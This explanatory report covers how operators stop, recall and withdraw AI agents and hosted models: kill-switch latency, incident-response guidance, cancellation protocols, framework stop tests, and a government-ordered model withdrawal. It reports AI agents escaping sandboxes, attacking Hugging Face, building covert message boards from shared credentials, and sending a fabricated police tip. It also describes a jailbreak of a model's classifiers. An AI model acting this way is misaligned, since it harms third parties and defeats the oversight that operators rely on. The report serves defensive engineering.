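The arrangement fails if somebody runs an engine that doesn't check with Control Room. According to Diario TI, OpenAI continuously uses ordinary programs and AI agents to search for such engines, whether started by accident or on purpose. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the company has published no independent assessment showing that it has closed every way around the check.

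A stopped job can keep receiving output for up to 35 seconds. The engines handle too many requests to get permission from Control Room each time, so they rely on a cache of recent answers. A job that received permission just before the stop order can keep using it until the cached answer expires, much as an agent can use a short-lived token after its principal has revoked it. OpenAI says it is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

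OpenAI has given two starting points for those 35 seconds. In its announcement, which Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reproduces, they start at "a decision to intervene". In a fuller statement that NDTV quotes, they start when Control Room receives the instruction. The second is more precise, and the difference matters if someone decides to stop a job but needs ten minutes to find out how.

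Control Room is fail-closed. If it breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it is working again. An attacker therefore can't free an agent by disabling Control Room, but an attacker or an ordinary bug can halt the research. A laboratory can probably tolerate that more easily than a business with customers waiting. At the time of the announcement, the fail-closed rule already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to its other research within days.

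CIOL explains that the research program itself may keep running after a stop, although it can't get more output through the controlled engines. Anything the program has already started outside the model may also continue. Control Room doesn't cover the models that serve OpenAI's customers. OpenAI says it has other ways to take those offline quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company gives no timings for them.

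### Detection, decision and propagation

Two months before the announcement, OpenAI had failed to stop a training run promptly. It already had reason to be careful, because in July 2026 its agents had broken out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* (Doan) reports that the agent sent at least 20 queries, including one for the capital of France.

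OpenAI's monitoring system, itself an AI model, raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent's request, according to CIOL. A person acknowledged the alert about three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

The total delay in stopping an agent has three parts. Detection lasts from the first harmful action to the alert, decision from the alert to the order to stop, and propagation from the order until the agent can do no more. Suppose an agent takes one action every two seconds:

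| Part of the delay | Example | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 12 minutes in September | 360 |
| Decision | About 2.5 hours in September, including the time the manual stop took to work | 4,500 |
| Propagation | At most 35 seconds with Control Room | About 17 |

The rate is only an illustration, and the real agent seems to have done little harm. The 35 seconds covers only propagation, not the time staff take to give the order. If Control Room had been in place in September and the staff had taken just as long to give the order, the agent would still have run for more than two and a half hours after the alert. At the illustrative rate, reducing the 35 seconds to zero would prevent at most 17 of nearly 4,900 actions.

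Control Room would have helped much more if it had made the automatic stop work. A stop order sent at the moment of the alert would have limited the agent to about 377 actions, including those it took before detection. Whether Control Room would have fixed the automatic stop depends on why it failed. OpenAI's announcement doesn't explicitly connect the new system with the September case.

People decide faster if there is already a rule for unclear cases. In August 2026 OpenAI described a rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An agent that acts every two seconds can still take 900 actions in that time. If the rule covered the September run, the staff took five times as long as it allowed, so a written rule may not be enough without practice in applying it.

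Detection can take far longer than it did in September. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder and chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga describes how one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the police in Philadelphia, which nobody detected for 72 days. No stop mechanism would have helped during that time, because nobody knew there was anything to stop. Better detection also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

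Participants at the NIST workshop shared Wiener's worry about machines that outpace people, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. An operator can let the monitor order the stop itself, but the monitor will sometimes stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

### Slowing, suspending or ending

The harm from those mistakes depends on what the monitor does to the agent. It can throttle the agent, limiting how many actions the agent may take in a given time. It can suspend the agent, which pauses its work but keeps its place in the task. Or it can end the run, which loses any progress the agent hasn't saved.

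Suspending jobs has long been routine on shared computers. In Altair's software for managing these computers, a suspended job stops executing but still occupies memory. OpenAI uses a similar approach with agents. After its model for long tasks behaved in unwanted ways during internal use, the company added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

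Suppose an alarm goes off about the agent that pays a firm's invoices, and the bookkeeper needs 30 minutes to investigate. A faulty agent loses the firm $100 a minute at full speed, or $3,000 in that time. At a tenth of its normal speed it loses $300. If the alarm is false, throttling costs $30 in late work and suspension costs $100, while ending the run costs $1,000 because the agent has to start the whole batch again. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, the average cost of each response is

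*p* × (cost if real) + (1 − *p*) × (cost if false).

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if it is real | Average at *p* = 1% | Average at *p* = 5% | Average at *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $0 | $3,000 | $30 | $150 | $900 |
| Throttle to a tenth | $30 | $300 | $33 | $44 | $111 |
| Suspend | $100 | $0 | $99 | $95 | $70 |
| End the run | $1,000 | $0 | $990 | $950 | $700 |

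With these invented figures, the firm should let the agent continue if the chance of a real fault is below about 1%, throttle it between 1% and 19%, and suspend it above 19%. Ending the run is never the cheapest first response, because suspension prevents the same loss and costs less. Ending the run makes more sense once the bookkeeper has confirmed the fault, or if a suspended agent might be able to resume by itself.

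The right response depends on what the agent is doing. Throttling would be nearly useless if the agent could empty the firm's account with a single payment. Suspension can also cause trouble if it interrupts a transfer between two accounts. The harness should finish or reverse the transfer before pausing the agent, unless the transfer is what set off the alarm.

The firm also has to know roughly what *p* is, which it can estimate from its own record. If two of its last 40 alarms were real, 5% is a reasonable starting point. Outsiders can't make the same calculation for Control Room because, as CIOL notes, OpenAI hasn't published how often the system has stopped jobs or how many of those stops were false alarms.

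Suspending first also makes a slow decision much less dangerous. If OpenAI's monitor had successfully suspended the September run when it raised the alert, the computers would have sat idle during the two and a half hours of confusion instead of running the agent.

### Evidence and restarting

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a set of ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, a recent executive order requires US agencies to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the title doesn't imply that the agents are cleverer than people.

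The guide covers agents that take significant actions without instruction and break their operator's limits. According to the National Law Review's summary, it advises operators to shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Pausing similar agents presumably matters because copies of one model in the same kind of environment may find the same gap. Operators should then cancel the credentials the agent has accessed, rebuild the environments it has compromised and remove anything that would let it return, such as hidden communication channels.

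The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that the guide calls for shutdown policies for when the monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Such a policy could extend fail-closed behaviour to detection, because an operator who stops agents only when an alarm sounds will let them keep running if the alarm is broken.

Stopping an agent can destroy the evidence of what it did. If an operator wipes a machine to be safe, nobody may be able to find out whether the agent had copied a password. The guide therefore tells operators to keep the model's weights, its environment and its network logs as far as an investigation needs them, along with records of any actions that the controls refused. The logs should be timestamped and tamper-resistant. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family than the one under investigation should cross-check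 them. Suspending the agent is better for an investigation than ending its run, because its working memory remains available.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate an incident. The TechRadar article gives 90 days as a typical retention period. The Philadelphia tip went unnoticed for 72 days, which would leave investigators 18 days to save the relevant records. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then 90-day logs from the breach would have been deleted. But keeping everything longer can conflict with privacy rules, so the National Law Review advises companies to resolve that conflict before an incident.

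Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified versions of the model and software, and check that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The guide suggests replaying the incident to see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk, and somebody should write down why they decided to resume. If the incident happened during training, the recovery mustn't reinforce the behaviour that caused it or make such behaviour harder to detect, because a model that learns only to avoid getting caught would be worse than the original.

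Before the guide appeared, OpenAI took a few of these steps in response to the September case. The company paused tool-use training for its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training restarted on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

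The TechRadar article mainly criticises the guide for being written for laboratories and neglecting the organisations their agents affect. The guide names four layers to monitor: the model, the harness, the computer and the network. It omits identity, meaning the accounts, OAuth approvals and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Identity records are valuable because the service that accepts a token keeps its own log, which the agent doesn't write. The article also warns that killing a process isn't enough if its tokens remain valid.

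The complaint is fair about monitoring but less fair about the response, since the guide advises operators to cancel credentials. It also refers readers to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. However, the advice on cancelling covers only credentials the operator controls. If a developer's agent got into the roaster's ordering system and created a new login there, the developer could end the agent's process within seconds, but the roaster would have to find and cancel the login. This division of work exists even though an author whose company sells security services has an interest in pointing it out.

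Organisations can also buy tools to stop their agents. The security company CrowdStrike sells an AI Kill Switch that ends an agent where it runs, blocks it from starting again and cuts its access to the company's network. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga cautions that a security team must first detect the harm and identify the right agent in time, and afterwards prove what the agent did.

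## Checking that no lent authority is left

After an agent stops, its principal still has to find out whether anything the agent set in motion can act later. Residual authority is power to act that survives after a principal has revoked its source. An agent's work can continue elsewhere even when the cancellation is confirmed, the token is revoked and the process is gone from the machine, which are the signs most operators look for.

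### A purchase after the recall

Zhu and Wang build their method for recalling long-running agents around a counterexample, which the café chain can illustrate. The chain belongs to a buying cooperative whose ordering agent places orders for several members. At 14:00 the chain's purchasing agent reserves 40 bags of beans with the roaster and leaves a message in the cooperative's queue, asking the ordering agent to turn the reservation into a purchase that night.

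At 15:00 the chain recalls its purchasing agent. The software managing the task acknowledges the cancellation, the roaster revokes the agent's token, and the process exits. At 23:00 the ordering agent reads the message and confirms the reservation with its own login, so the chain buys 40 bags of beans.

The cancellation applied to the purchasing agent's task, but that agent had already sent the message. The revoked token also belonged to the purchasing agent, and the ordering agent didn't need it. The hotel booking in the Lisbon example also went through after a recall, but only because the agent had already sent the request to the hotel. In this case, nobody had placed an order when the chain acted, and the chain could have removed the message during the next eight hours if it had known where to look.

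Authority can also survive in places such as a scheduled job, an automatic retry, a token made from an earlier token, or a webhook (an automatic call from one service to another when something happens). New agents can inherit it too. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another held shared credentials for a software repository, and they used it as a message board. Staff halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, on which about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then joined the attack. Stopping the first agents presumably left in place the access that had made a message board possible.

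### What "cancelled" means in MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (2025), or MCP, is a standard way for AI programs to use outside tools. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard way for agents to hand tasks to one another. In both, cancellation is a request that the other side might not fulfil.

Under MCP's November 2025 rules, a server that received a valid cancellation had to mark the task as cancelled and was supposed to try to stop it. The task stayed marked as cancelled even if the work then finished. The café chain could have seen "cancelled" next to an order that the roaster was about to fill.

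Chang and McCaffrey (2026), in *Tasks Extension*, replaced those rules with looser but more realistic ones. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". If the work finishes first, the server can now mark the task as completed. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This is convenient for ordinary software but a mistake during a recall, because the client needs the task's identifier to find out what happened.

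The revision also removed the command for listing tasks, because many servers can't tell which tasks belong to which caller and a list might expose other people's work. The reason is good, but a principal that hasn't kept its task identifiers can't get them from the server.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that cancels a single request should ignore any response that arrives afterwards. Doing so may discard the only evidence that an action went through. Zhan and colleagues point out that A2A doesn't guarantee cancellation either ("success is not guaranteed") and has no command for cancelling everything at once.

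Whether a cancelled tool stops can depend on how its programmer wrote it. The Model Context Protocol's official toolkit for the Ruby programming language doesn't force a tool to stop, so a long-running tool has to keep checking whether anyone has cancelled it. *Nexus* (2026) tests such checks in 24 runs of a twelve-stage job. The researchers requested cancellation after the third stage of each run. Half the runs checked for a cancellation before each stage, and the others never checked. The system marked every run as cancelled, including those that finished all twelve stages.

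Cooperative cancellation is often unavoidable, because a remote service may have passed the point where it can safely stop. Zhu and Wang accept this, but they object to treating the acknowledgement as proof that the work has ended.

### Stop controls in six frameworks

Developers usually build agents with a framework, a package of ready-made code that includes controls for pausing, cancelling and setting time limits. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

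Khan wrote the smallest program that could expose each kind of failure and decided beforehand what would count as a failure. The programs contained no language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each action wrote a log entry as it took effect, so the log showed whether the action happened before or after the stop.

In every framework, at least one setup let an action take effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, a strand of the program that runs alongside the main one. In three of those frameworks, Khan also tried tools that ran on the main thread and regularly gave up control, and cancellation worked. An operator who presses "cancel" can't see which kind of tool is running.

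Both versions of LangGraph also repeated work. If an agent made a payment and then paused for approval, resuming it restarted the step and made the payment again. Three of the other frameworks kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it. Time limits failed in several ways. In some frameworks, an action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late action had finished.

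The most serious failure was in the five frameworks that can pause an agent until a person approves an action. In all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause, so rejecting the plan came too late to stop it. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out when this happens. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request took effect during the pause, while none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did.

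This failure occurs only when an agent's model requests several actions at once. Khan gave four models tasks likely to produce such requests, and in 215 of 1,200 runs an action took effect while the approval was pending. The rate was 44% with GPT-4o, 19% with Llama 3.3, 9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero with a DeepSeek model. The failure is probably less common than these tasks suggest, because models usually took consequential actions one at a time on an independent set of customer-service tasks. The models are also old as of December 2026, and newer ones may group their actions differently. The framework offers no protection when a model does group them.

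Khan found 13 public reports in which users and developers described related failures. They show that some of these problems occur outside the laboratory, but they can't show how often. None describes an action that took effect while somebody was deciding whether to approve it.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is an intermediary that every action has to pass through. With SoundGate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the 1,200 runs. Like other intermediaries, it can't control actions that bypass it.

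### Why cancelling everything downstream is wrong

If the café chain cancelled everything its purchasing agent had any contact with, to be safe, it would stop the cooperative's ordering agent, which also buys flour for a bakery. A full cascade would have stopped the shared payments agent in the same way.

Zhan and colleagues measured this trade-off in a smart-home system. A planning agent gave an assistant a schedule with a wrong entry, and an alarm went off 15 seconds after the assistant began using it. When the schedule was withdrawn at that point, an average of 13 more wrong commands still reached a lamp. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped ten correct commands from an unrelated agent. The researchers' own system, Airlock, records which agents have read which data. It blocked all the wrong commands after the alarm and let the unrelated agent continue. Airlock tracks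 bad data, while a recall has to track authority, but in both cases cutting off too little lets wrong commands through and cutting off too much stops legitimate work.

VERA's rule for agents with more than one grant would keep the ordering agent running because the bakery still authorises it. But the chain's message would still be in the queue, and the ordering agent might carry out the chain's job under the bakery's authority. Zhu and Wang call this laundering.

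They would let a job continue only if it gets a new approval that doesn't depend on the retired authority, covers the same job, and grants no wider permissions. Suppose the chain and the bakery ordered a milk delivery together. If either could have ordered it alone, the bakery can approve the order again and keep it. If the order needed consent from both, it has to end when the chain withdraws.

### Zhu and Wang's protocol

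Every grant carries a version number, and the protocol begins by moving the chain from version 7 to version 8 in a central record. After that, nobody can issue, extend or delegate authority under version 7. The same step freezes the list of services to check and the list of messages that agents have already sent between services under version 7.

This doesn't stop the ordering agent, because it received its job before the change. Each service that can accept an action therefore needs a barrier, a rule to refuse any request that relies on version 7. The roaster would then refuse the confirmation at 23:00, even though the ordering agent's login was valid, because the job depended on the chain's old authority.

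The barriers can't all go up at the same instant. If the chain retires version 7 at 15:00:00 and the roaster's barrier goes up at 15:00:20, the roaster may accept an order at 15:00:12. The order stands, but the roaster has to give the chain a signed receipt for it. Each service uses the sequence of events in its own log to decide which orders came before its barrier, so the method works even if the chain's and the roaster's clocks disagree.

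The check must account separately for messages in transit. The cooperative could send a message and then truthfully report that it had none waiting to go out. The roaster could report that nothing had come in, just before the message arrived. Anyone combining the two reports would wrongly conclude that no work was left.

Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier to prevent this. Three sets of identifiers have to match exactly: the messages that services report sending, the messages on the list from 15:00, and the messages with a known outcome. A message has a known outcome if the recipient accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the service enforces. Comparing totals would not be enough, because a missing message and a duplicate could cancel out. If the recipient accepted a message, the job it started also has to be accounted for.

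The services sign their reports, and a checking program combines them into one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies | What the chain should do |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Every listed service has a working barrier, and every job and message has an acceptable outcome | Treat the old authority as ended at those services |
| Not finished | Evidence shows a job still open, a message without an outcome or an action accepted after a barrier went up | Close the remaining route |
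| Cannot tell | No open route is known, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | Get the evidence or isolate the service |

One known open job makes the verdict "not finished", even if other services haven't replied. Waiting alone never changes "cannot tell" to "finished". A service that stays offline can therefore delay a "finished" verdict forever, which is inconvenient but safer than assuming it has no open jobs.

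Some services make it impossible to confirm that a recall is finished. Suppose a freight company takes jobs through a web form, with no way to list, block or cancel them, and the jobs never expire. Its computer may have lost the chain's job, or it may carry out the job next Tuesday, and the chain sees the same thing today either way. Any method that declared the recall finished in the first case would wrongly declare it finished in the second. Better software at the chain can't fix this, because the missing information is at the freight company.

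"Finished" also applies only to the services on the list. If the chain forgot to list a packaging supplier that its agent could order from, the protocol can't correct the mistake. Zhu and Wang's mathematical proof assumes a complete list, honest reports and barriers that no request can bypass, and few companies could guarantee all three today.

### Results with and without barriers

Zhu and Wang tested a working version of the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 had the outcome they had specified. In seven cases, an action that was already scheduled arrived after a stop:

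| What the operator did before the late action arrived | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received an acknowledgement | 2 | Accepted both |
| Retired the authority but put up no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the authority and put up a barrier | 2 | Rejected both |
| Did both, then restarted the record system from its saved data | 1 | Rejected |
| Did both while another program still held an older copy of the records | 1 | Rejected |

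In the first three rows, the worker program scheduled the action before the operator stepped in and sent it after acknowledging the cancellation. The barrier was the only relevant difference between the second and third rows, so it must have caused the rejection. Retiring the authority prevents new grants but doesn't block work already in progress.

The other ten cases included incomplete evidence and jobs with two sponsors. The result was "cannot tell" in both cases with missing evidence, and "not finished" when a job was left open or a message was still in transit.

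Zhu and Wang also altered the records of completed tests in 44 ways, for example by making a message appear to have been sent after the cutoff. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time, so a simple check for tampering would have missed the changes. A separately written checking program rejected all 44 because the events they described broke the protocol's rules.

These results show that the program follows its own design, but they are little evidence of how it would perform in a real company. The services were simulations on one machine, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. Zhu and Wang chose the cases, set the expected outcomes and wrote the checking program. The cases were not a random sample of real recalls, and even if they had been, 17 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 16%. The tests also did not measure how many real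 suppliers could put up a barrier, or how long it would take them.

Airlock's larger test suggests that delay is a practical difficulty. With 63 agents, records reached the central computer tens of seconds late, and faulty actions took effect in the meantime. In 21 of 22 runs, some took effect after the alarm, though the system never wrongly reported that it had contained the problem.

### Ending authority and undoing effects

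Confirming that a recall is finished doesn't undo the agent's earlier actions, so the café chain might still have 40 bags of beans it doesn't want, even with a perfect record of the recall.

The chain can reverse some actions. It can compensate for others, such as financial trades, which Tomašev and colleagues class as irreversible, by taking a second action that makes up for some or all of the first. Some effects can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

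| What the agent did | What the principal can do | What is left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved 40 bags | Release the reservation | Usually nothing |
| Changed the delivery address | Change it back | Any delivery that has already gone to the wrong place |
| Bought 40 bags | Return or resell them | A fee or a loss on the price |
| Sold shares | Buy the same number back | The difference in price, and possibly tax |
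| Emailed the chain's prices to a competitor | Ask the competitor to delete the email | The competitor's knowledge of the prices |

An action can become harder to undo over time. The chain can release the reservation at 22:00, but after 23:00 the reservation has become a purchase that the chain has to return. Khan therefore measures each action at its commit point, after which the tool can't undo it on its own. A principal can gain time by having agents make reservations and drafts where a service offers them, and by setting a delay before these become purchases or sent messages.

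Zhu and Wang treat compensation as separate work that needs its own authorisation. If the chain revokes all its logins with the roaster in a recall, it may have no way to return the beans. A barrier could also block a refund the agent had requested but the roaster had not yet processed. Before the recall, the chain should give a member of staff a separate login for corrections and save a list of unfinished refunds.

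Restoring an earlier copy of the agent's software is no substitute. LangGraph can return a workflow to a saved state, but Zhan and colleagues point out that it then reruns every later step. The roaster wouldn't get its beans back, and the repeated steps might order another 40 bags.

The agent's memory may also need repair. In the smart-home test, the assistant had stored the faulty schedule before the later alarm. Airlock protected the lamp, but the assistant gave users no correct answers from then on. An operator has to remove the bad information before restarting such an agent.

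### A shutdown rehearsal

Few services support a protocol like Zhu and Wang's, but a company can apply its logic in a practice recall. The café chain could run one with its purchasing agent on a quiet Monday, with staff ready to place any urgent orders.

Staff list every login, token, subagent, queue, scheduled job and supplier the agent can use, along with the identifiers of its current tasks. As well as the agent's settings, they should check suppliers' invoices and login records, which may show access that everyone has forgotten. For each route, staff write down who can block it and how to reach that person.

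They then plant some harmless test jobs. One might be an order for a single bag of beans, waiting in the cooperative's queue until after the stop. Another could be a small order for the bakery, placed with its agreement, which should survive the stop. Without such jobs, a rehearsal would show that the agent had stopped, but not whether work remained elsewhere.

One person gives the stop order, and someone else records when each step takes effect. The first step should be to block new grants, or the agent could get a replacement token while staff are cancelling the old one. Next, suppliers refuse requests that depend on the agent's authority, and staff cancel its tasks and end its processes. In a real emergency, the sequence might start with whichever supplier could cause the largest loss.

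Staff try each login and token from another computer. A refusal is better evidence than a success message from the server that revoked the credential. Staff should try to place an order as well as look up a price, because a service may check the two permissions separately. Ordering only one bag limits the cost if the credential still works.

A single refusal doesn't prove that the agent's access is gone. If one of the roaster's five servers hasn't processed the cancellation, and each attempt goes to a server at random, one attempt has a 20% chance of reaching that server. Twenty attempts have about a 99% chance of reaching it at least once. Staff should also restore a backup of the agent on an isolated test system and check that its old credentials don't work there either.

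**Waiting period.** The chain has to wait at least as long as the slowest known route takes. If tokens last an hour, the cooperative's queue runs overnight and the roaster retries failed orders for three days, an hour without activity is very weak evidence that no authority is left. Waiting three days plus a margin would cover all three. For a monthly standing order, the chain would need to check the schedule directly and should keep the order's entry open until the next date has passed.

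**Record of unknowns.** Staff give each route one of the three verdicts, along with the evidence. The result might look like this:

| Route | Evidence after four days | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Roaster | Refused every test order and confirmed that no jobs were pending | Finished |
| Cooperative's queue | The one-bag test order was still waiting | Not finished |
| Freight company | Refused the login but couldn't say whether it had accepted any jobs | Cannot tell |

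The overall verdict is "not finished". Once the cooperative deletes the test order and confirms that nothing else is waiting, the verdict becomes "cannot tell". A manager may accept the remaining risk, but shouldn't change the entry to "finished".

One successful rehearsal isn't enough. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a stop test that failed once in ten runs, and the developers never found out why. The chain should repeat the rehearsal several times, and again after any change to the agent's framework or tools, since Khan's results show that whether cancellation works can depend on how a tool runs.

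Every check of the freight company will give the same result until the company offers a way to see or block pending jobs. The chain can ask for this when it renews the contract. Until then, it could give the agent a prepaid freight account holding no more than the chain can afford to lose.

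## Withdrawing a hosted model, and who can order it

The developer of a hosted model is in a much better position than the café chain, which couldn't find out whether its freight company still had a job to carry out. Every answer comes from a machine the developer owns or rents, so the developer can end the loan by no longer answering requests, without finding copies or asking the customer to cooperate.

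Customers can use Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so a full withdrawal also requires those three companies to act. But Anthropic knows who they are and how to reach them, whereas a developer can rarely identify and contact everyone who has downloaded a model file.

### From one request to the whole service

The narrowest step is to block a single request. Anthropic runs classifiers, small AI systems that look for signs of misuse, alongside its model Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The customer keeps their account and usually still gets an answer.

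| Step | Who loses what | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Block a request | One user loses one answer from that model | Which requests are dangerous |
| Slow or suspend an account | One customer loses some or all access | Which account is causing the trouble |
| Disable one ability, such as running code | Everyone who uses that ability | Which ability is causing the harm |
| Limit the model to approved customers | Everyone not on the list | Whom to trust |
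| Withdraw the model | All its users, who may still have the developer's other models | Only that the model should stop |
| End the service | All customers | Only that everything should stop |

The broad steps cause more disruption but require less information. To suspend one account, a developer has to identify the right one, and the person behind it may open another or go through a reseller. Withdrawing the model from everyone avoids both problems.

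Customers keep the answers they already have, so a firm that used the model to write its invoicing software can keep running that software. They also keep their own data, although they may have to export anything they stored with the developer. A hacker who used the model to find a security flaw still knows about the flaw.

Customers may even keep some of the model's skill through distillation, which involves asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Anthropic has often warned of foreign laboratories, such as China's DeepSeek, distilling its models. Cutting off their accounts would prevent further copying but wouldn't affect a model they had already trained.

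### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 was for the public, and its classifiers were supposed to prevent people from using the model's hacking skills.

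Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, and he did so that day.

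On Friday 12 June the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had 90 minutes and had received no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

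Lutnick's letter used export controls, the rules that restrict which goods and technology may leave the country. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their home country. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

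The order didn't mention American customers, but Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A U.S. billing address doesn't show whether a customer is a citizen. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, and even a check that caught 99% of foreign nationals would miss a million of them if 100 million used the service.

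The company announced the suspension on its status page at 12:50 a.m. on 13 June (copied in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, 2026). The site appears to use Universal Time, which would make it 8:50 p.m. on Friday in Washington, three and a half hours after the letter. About 35 minutes later, Amazon's cloud service posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions" (copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). Both models were offline by 10 p.m.

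Customers had no warning, and accounts differ on whether Anthropic had any. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an administration official who said the government had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. But the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable before the launch and approved it. Both accounts could be true if the official meant a request made on the Friday. In Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the dates.

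Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* puts the number of organisations at more than 100.

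On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. According to 9to5Mac, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, though the cloud companies' versions could take longer. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected organisations.

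Fable returned with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The restored model is slightly more restrictive than before because the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

### Hours to withdraw, weeks to restore

Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw Fable, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Very few recalls of any kind are that fast. However, that doesn't include the time spent on detection or the government's decision, and the public had already been able to use Fable for three days.

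Restoring Fable took more than 18 days. A developer can turn a model back on about as quickly as it can turn one off, so nearly all of that time went to negotiation and new safeguards.

Opus 4.8 and the rest of Anthropic's range kept working after the withdrawal, as Amazon told customers in its notice. But people the order didn't cover also lost access to the withdrawn models, because the order distinguished users by nationality and Anthropic's systems didn't. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly, and apparently nobody else lost access. Both that request and the list of 26 June were workable because Anthropic could identify the organisations involved without having to check their employees' nationalities.

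An official who wants a narrow withdrawal therefore has to describe the target in terms the developer can check. Developers could carry out a wider range of orders if they collected more information, but asking every user for a passport would be expensive and intrusive. It would also create a large store of identity documents for someone to steal.

### Was the order justified?

Officials gave several reasons, and each implied a different point at which Anthropic should get its models back. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, who advises the administration on technology, described a narrower problem in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*. He said that a trusted partner had broken Fable's guardrails, which could expose Mythos's abilities to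 the wrong people, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

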